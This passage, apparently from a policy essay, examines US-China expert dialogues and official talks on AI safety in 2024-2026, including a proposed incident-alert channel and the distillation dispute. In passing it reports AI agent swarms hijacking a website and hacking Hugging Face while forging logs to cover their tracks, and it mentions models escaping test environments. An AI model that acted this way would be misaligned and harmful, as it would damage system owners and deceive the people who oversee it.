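The lack of earlier contact that RAND blames for the failure to share with China may explain what happened in 1982, but it explains less about the 1990s. By 1994, Chinese and American weapons scientists had exchanged visits for years, and the Chinese side had raised weapons safety as a possible subject for joint work. Hecker's team thought an accidental detonation of the explosives in a Chinese warhead might set off a nuclear explosion, so Americans had something useful to offer.

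Hecker wanted to include weapons safety in a new exchange programme between American and Chinese laboratories. The State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised it, and many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker says that the American laboratories lost their close ties with Chinese weapons designers as a result. Contact between the laboratories wasn't enough to allow help with weapons safety, though it may have been necessary.

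American officials had a different worry about Pakistan. According to RAND, they feared that better control over launches would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger. RAND again mentions the lack of earlier contact. But the three cases also differ in law, politics, technology and the rival's likely behaviour, so we can't tell from them how much contact mattered.

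### How closely should rivals work together?

Joint research is the most ambitious option. Bucknall and colleagues see a good case for it in verification, and Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to share experience of how models fail. Joint research assumes that scientists can separate what they share from what they protect, and that governments will eventually use the results. A backdoor hidden by a partner in a joint tool, or a shared method that soon turned up in a rival's weapons, would count against this approach. Joint work can also succeed technically and then go unused, as happened with the method of estimating a reactor's past plutonium production from its graphite.

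Sheehan (2026) proposes something looser in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment in July. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own systems safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and experts exchange warnings, testing methods and experience of regulation, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. Sheehan also opposes letting China trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

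Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. This is sensible in principle, but safety and capability have no common scale, and a 2% gain could matter a lot if it were in the ability to design a pathogen.

Safety in parallel should work best against dangers that hurt a careless country first. A company that might lose control of its own model has a reason to test for this even if its rivals don't. But separate action won't be enough if a state will hold back only when it expects its rival to do the same, as in the earlier example of Norland and Sudland's virus. Sheehan says the dialogue would not depend on trust, because officials can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan acknowledges that a government may understand a risk and still not act on it. If laboratories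 in both countries dropped safety tests whenever a competitor pulled ahead, this would be strong evidence against the proposal.

Cooperation on nuclear materials provides some evidence in its favour. From 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists to measure and track nuclear material. By July 1994, five had completed long stays in the United States, and Hecker says they laid the foundation of China's system. When Hecker visited a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing that year, its safety and security practices were lax or non-existent, but they have since improved dramatically. Hecker promoted these exchanges, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also helped, so the training may deserve less credit than Hecker gives it. In 2016, the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear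 security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July.

RAND prefers a narrower option that would avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on matters such as risk management and incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of reporting, so Americans could learn from them. Kimmel would also begin with incidents and the lessons each government drew from them, but would let the talks develop into closer technical cooperation. Xiao suggests emergency contact points and a way for each government to notify the other of serious AI failures.

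Industry offers an encouraging precedent. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, Ding described how nuclear operators founded an international association after the Chernobyl disaster. Such associations let companies share safety data privately and press the worst performers to improve. Companies don't need to encourage reporting in the same way to take part. American aviation protects people who report mistakes, while China, where staff feared punishment for reporting, increased the punishment for not reporting.

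Airlines have reason to exchange incident reports because one company's accident damages the others, but a government might be pleased to learn that its rival's AI had failed. Reports could also reveal strengths, such as a model's ability to break out of a test environment. An exchange between countries would fail if they reported only trivial incidents or reported serious ones too late. Existing channels give some reason for doubt. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect a call that the American defence secretary tried to make on a crisis line.

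Some American policymakers would rather avoid engagement. Kimmel, who disagrees with them, summarises their argument: China gives up very little in talks, uses them to delay action and look responsible, and may mean something different by words such as "secure". In 2015, for example, the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets online to help their companies, but neither could enforce a rule that depended on the other's intentions. This position assumes that China gains more from talks than the United States does, and that a lack of contact does little harm. It would be much stronger with clear evidence that important secrets had leaked through expert dialogues.

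The usual example is the Cox Report of 1999, in which a congressional committee concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. Hecker says that the report ended the laboratory exchanges. The committee began by investigating exports of missile and satellite technology, then turned to the weapons laboratories in October 1998 because of evidence that an informant had brought to the CIA in 1995. The exchange programme held its first workshops in 1996 and began joint projects in 1997, so it can't have caused that leak, although earlier visits might have contributed.

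Information also went the other way. Agnew brought rock samples home from the Chinese test site because Los Alamos wanted to know how the ground there carried seismic waves. In 1990 another group of five Americans visited the site, three of whom worked in intelligence analysis. Refusing to help may not keep a technology from a rival. By 1994 Hecker's team thought China might already have had Russian help with the locks that Washington had refused to share.

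## Tracing influence: what governments did with expert advice on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in May 2024, more than four years after the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University started their unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a few sentences about human control, a forum for further talks, and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Experts had recommended versions of all three, but there is little public evidence that their advice led the governments to act, and other explanations fit the timing better.

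| Date | Official step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet in California | They agree to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | No joint statement and no second round |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | They affirm human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | They agree to start a dialogue on AI |
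| 20 September 2026 | Trade negotiators meet in New York | First session of the dialogue; the United States proposes a notification system |
| 24–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | They confirm the dialogue and agree to set up an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | An understanding on military AI, according to the American side |
| 27 November 2026 | Reported date of the dialogue's next session | No public confirmation by early December that it took place |

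### Geneva, Lima and a long gap

At the Geneva talks, American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials about American restrictions on technology. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts privately in July and October 2023, and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety took place that October. These meetings came early enough to have influenced the presidents' decision to hold talks. The Beijing red lines came too late for that, because the scientists presented them to Chinese officials in March 2024, four months after the decision. The red lines could still have affected what officials discussed in Geneva, but nothing the governments published afterwards suggests that they did.

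The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is easier to trace to American policy than to any dialogue. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise about their own weapons in 2022. China's acceptance is harder to explain, because two months earlier it had declined to join about 60 countries in a declaration with a similar line. Chinese participants in unofficial talks may have told their government that the sentence was harmless. Xi may also have wanted his last meeting with Biden to produce a result. As far as anybody knows, neither country was planning to let a computer launch its missiles, so the promise required almost no change.

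After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments held no talks devoted to AI for about 20 months. The experts kept meeting, in Singapore, Shanghai and elsewhere, so their meetings can't explain why official talks stopped and later restarted, although they might explain some of what the officials discussed.

### From the Beijing summit to New York

In May 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the idea as discussed in May but not yet formalised. AI was a small part of the summit. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the results mainly as deals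 for American workers, farmers and industry.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which echoed the scientists' London statement of the month before. This is probably the closest match between an expert statement and an official position in the record. But both could have been reactions to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public to stop hackers from exploiting it. If so, the scientists and Bessent may have agreed only because they had followed the same news.

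In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, and forged logs to cover their tracks. These incidents, which Reuters described in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, published in The Korea Times, gave the US and Chinese governments a reason to talk that did not depend on expert forecasts.

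The same report contains the best evidence that an unofficial channel mattered. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an American-Chinese Track II dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official talks. Shortly beforehand, participants in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing had also discussed limits on AI.

So at least one participant in an unofficial dialogue helped to prepare official talks. However, Mundie was carrying the American government's proposals, not the experts'. Similarly, in 1967 officials in Washington briefed the American arms controllers before they flew to Moscow. A go-between can make agreement more likely by letting each government find out, without making a formal offer, what the other would reject. This influence differs from the kind Haas described, in which experts change what leaders believe about a problem.

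The proposals had little in common with the scientists' demands. The scientists had asked for mandatory registration and outside audits, but Washington suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. At about the same time, China joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, one of the few texts both governments signed in 2026. This agreement, from a G20 meeting, was meant to discourage rules specifically for AI, which went against what the experts wanted.

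The case for expert influence is better inside China. Shortly before the talks, China's cyberspace regulator warned publicly about "extreme AI loss of control risks". The Chinese scientists who attend the international dialogues had long worried about these risks, but official Chinese documents from 2024 discussed them much less than American ones did. The scientists may have persuaded the regulator, but the warning also came after the Hugging Face attack, which may have been enough to convince it.

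Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also lead their countries' trade talks, met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry described the AI session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

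### What the Washington summit settled

The summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but other reports announced an agreement to create a dialogue and an emergency channel. Much of the difference comes from timing, since the article was online several hours before the White House published its account of the results.

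ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official texts, which match in substance. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

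Kelly and colleagues were still right in one sense, because neither text limits what anyone may build or do with AI. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The AI items also came in a package with many unrelated ones. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a repost of the American fact sheet, lists tariff recommendations for $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal, and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

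### Shenzhen and the missing details

On 10 November Bessent gave more detail on what the Americans wanted. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. The experts' statements cover both subjects. But Trump had already signed an order in June that set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, so the idea of testing before release may have reached the talks through American domestic policy.

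A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack.

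Accounts of the results of the Shenzhen meeting differ. Bessent reported a promise of human involvement in major military operations. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but not that promise. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump spoke in favour of minimal safeguards and, when reporters asked what these would be, said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The presidents may have reached an understanding that China preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound firmer than it was.

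The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that it took place. This is only weak evidence of trouble, because the session may have been held quietly or delayed by a few weeks.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary on the US-China AI talks, Gilad Abiri points out that an alert only helps after something has gone wrong. He thinks the governments should now discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Scientists at the Venice dialogue had made much the same demand two years earlier.

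### Why a matching idea proves little

Experts proposed an incident channel before the governments agreed to one. RAND, for example, recommended cooperation on incident reporting in 2025. But officials could easily have thought of the channel themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and governments have turned to similar arrangements ever since.

A match between policy and expert advice is stronger evidence of influence when the advice is unusual. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a historian initially thinks there is a 30% chance that experts were the source of a new policy. If they were, the policy will match their advice. If they weren't, it may still match by coincidence. For something as common as a hotline, the chance of a coincidence might be 60%, so a match raises the historian's estimate from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about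 42%. For something unusual, such as denying market access to countries that fail an AI audit, the chance of a coincidence might be only 5%, and a match would raise the estimate to about 90%. The official texts contain nothing that distinctive. They have no red lines, no registration of large models and no audits.

Most of the record can be explained without the experts' influence. The AI security incidents of 2026 explain why both governments became worried about cyberattacks in particular. The narrowing gap between American and Chinese models explains why Washington might now want an arrangement with Beijing, since a country that is far ahead has less to fear from its rival's models and less reason to discuss them. Reuters reported that American officials were worried about a future Chinese model with Mythos's abilities, and that Chinese firms had already presented products they described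 as similar.

Summit politics explains the dates especially well. Every step in the record came at or just before a leaders' meeting, except the Geneva talks, which an earlier leaders' meeting had ordered, and the session due in late November. Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major result to present at the Washington summit. An agreement to keep talking is useful for this because leaders can announce it without giving anything up.

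The American government may also have wanted information. In July, former officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (reported in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Guest and Williams worried that unofficial dialogues could have the same effect.

These explanations don't exclude a role for experts. Someone had to explain to officials what an AI agent is and why 700 of them might be dangerous, and dialogue participants are among the obvious candidates. To show that they made the difference, a historian would need evidence that officials changed their minds after a briefing and before an incident or a summit gave them another reason to. Decades of archival research have not settled this question for Pugwash.

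### Calls that nobody answered

The two governments have a poor record with crisis channels:

- In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.
- In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.
- In February 2023 the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call about the spy balloon.
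- In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China suspended talks on arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

The closest precedent for an AI incident is the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said the bombing was an accident and wanted to explain, but the Chinese side did not want to hear this, and many Chinese people still do not believe it. If the US government's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese network, the government would be in much the same position, and would first have to convince China that the attack was not deliberate.

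Even if somebody answers, they may not believe the alert. Suppose Norland, one of the invented rivals from earlier sections, tells Sudland that a runaway model is attacking Sudland's power grid. The warning gives Sudland time to defend itself, but Norland would also have good reason to send it if Norland had planned the attack. Details that Sudland can check, such as which computers the model is using, would make the alert more credible, but they might also reveal something about Norland's systems.

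Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which runs the dialogue with Brookings, told Lim and Kok that the system does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. Sun said it would need designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. This is sensible, but earlier channels also had designated contacts and failed because one government decided not to talk, which better procedures can't prevent.

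Military contacts have improved recently. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials from the two defence ministries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and that a working group on safety at sea met in Shanghai later that month. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow because American officials disagree about it. These contacts are encouraging, but they show only that the channels work when relations are fairly good.

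### The distillation dispute and the absent companies

American officials were accusing Chinese companies of theft while they prepared the AI talks. The accusations concern distillation, which means training a model on the output of a larger, more expensive one. A developer can send a leading model many thousands of questions and train its own model to give similar answers, which costs much less than developing a similar model from scratch.

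In June Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to help create its own model, K3. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns". They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

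Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Two models may give similar answers because one was trained on the other's answers, or because both were trained on the same public text, some of it written by AI systems. The companies that say they were copied may have better evidence, such as records of suspicious accounts, but they also have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors.

The dispute matters for safety because a distilled model may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also gives the two governments something to quarrel about at meetings meant to address common dangers. Washington wanted to put distillation on the agenda, which could have made the talks resemble those in Geneva, where each side listed its complaints. However, the dispute is not an argument against expert dialogues, because a company needs access to a rival's model to distil it and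 doesn't need to attend a conference.

Unlike the Singapore meetings on safety research, the official talks give companies no formal role, as Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok. This is a serious gap in a system for reporting incidents, because a government usually learns that a private model has gone wrong only when the company tells it. Even the company may not know, since the Hugging Face case showed, according to Reuters, that swarms of agents could act undetected for months.

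Including companies in the talks would cause other difficulties, because some of the Chinese firms are on American restricted lists and American companies would have to meet competitors they accuse of copying them. Each government could instead require its own companies to report serious incidents promptly, then pass the most important reports to the other. This would keep the rival companies apart, but it would need the kind of domestic regulation that both governments had just agreed to discourage.

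### Sidelined, disconnected or merely early?

Kalish (2025) argues that competition between the great powers sidelined an otherwise well-formed epistemic community. This describes 2025 fairly well, when the experts kept meeting and the governments did not. But it is doubtful that the community was well formed, since even the regular signatories of the joint statements lack agreed standards of proof. Competition also can't be the whole explanation, because it was at least as fierce in September 2026, when the governments opened a dialogue twelve days after the formal accusation of theft. Competition probably explains why the governments agreed on so little better than it explains whether they talk at all.

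Yaqi Li argues instead, in a 2026 essay for China Focus, that research cooperation survived the political freeze but had no reliable route into policy. This mostly fits the record, although in 2026 there was a route to the executive branch through Mundie, a well-connected former executive. There is no sign that the hundreds of researchers who signed joint statements could use it. Li also implies that a better route would lead to more cooperation, which doesn't follow. The Trump administration heard many calls for mandatory safety rules, including from employees of American AI companies, and opposed such rules anyway.

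In Kimmel's September poll, former negotiators expected less from official talks than AI safety experts did. The poll had only thirteen respondents, so one or two unusual people could account for the difference. The difference is still plausible, since the negotiators had watched earlier channels fail, while the safety experts mostly knew how urgent the problem was. So far, events have been closer to the negotiators' expectations. They could still be wrong if the next AI accident is bad enough, because past negotiations are a poor guide to how governments behave after a kind of disaster that has never happened.

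All three readings judge a process that is only a few months old, which weakens them. Soviet and American scientists were discussing missile defences by 1964, and the treaty came eight years later. If unofficial talks on AI take as long, the meetings that began in 2023 would not produce a treaty before about 2031. AI is developing so quickly that an agreement designed around today's systems might be useless by then.

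### How far the governments have gone

Experts from rival countries meet regularly, and officials have begun to do so. Some scientists have set out their agreement in joint statements. Officials have agreed that AI carries shared risks, but have not published a joint account of what they are.

The governments have adopted two procedures, the dialogue and the incident channel, although the channel may not be operating yet. They have not adopted any limit on building or releasing AI systems. The closest they have come is the 2024 nuclear statement and the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, which both concern how armed forces use AI.

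Almost nothing is known yet about compliance. No one has reported a breach of the nuclear statement, but nobody inspects the two countries' command systems, so a breach could easily stay secret. The military understanding would be even harder to check because, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes, the governments have not explained which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. If an officer has ten seconds to approve a computer-generated list of targets, the two governments could disagree about whether that is human control or a formality.

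The incident channel should be easier to judge. A model from one country will probably cause serious damage in the other eventually, and it will then become clear whether anyone sent an alert and anyone answered. Before then, Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
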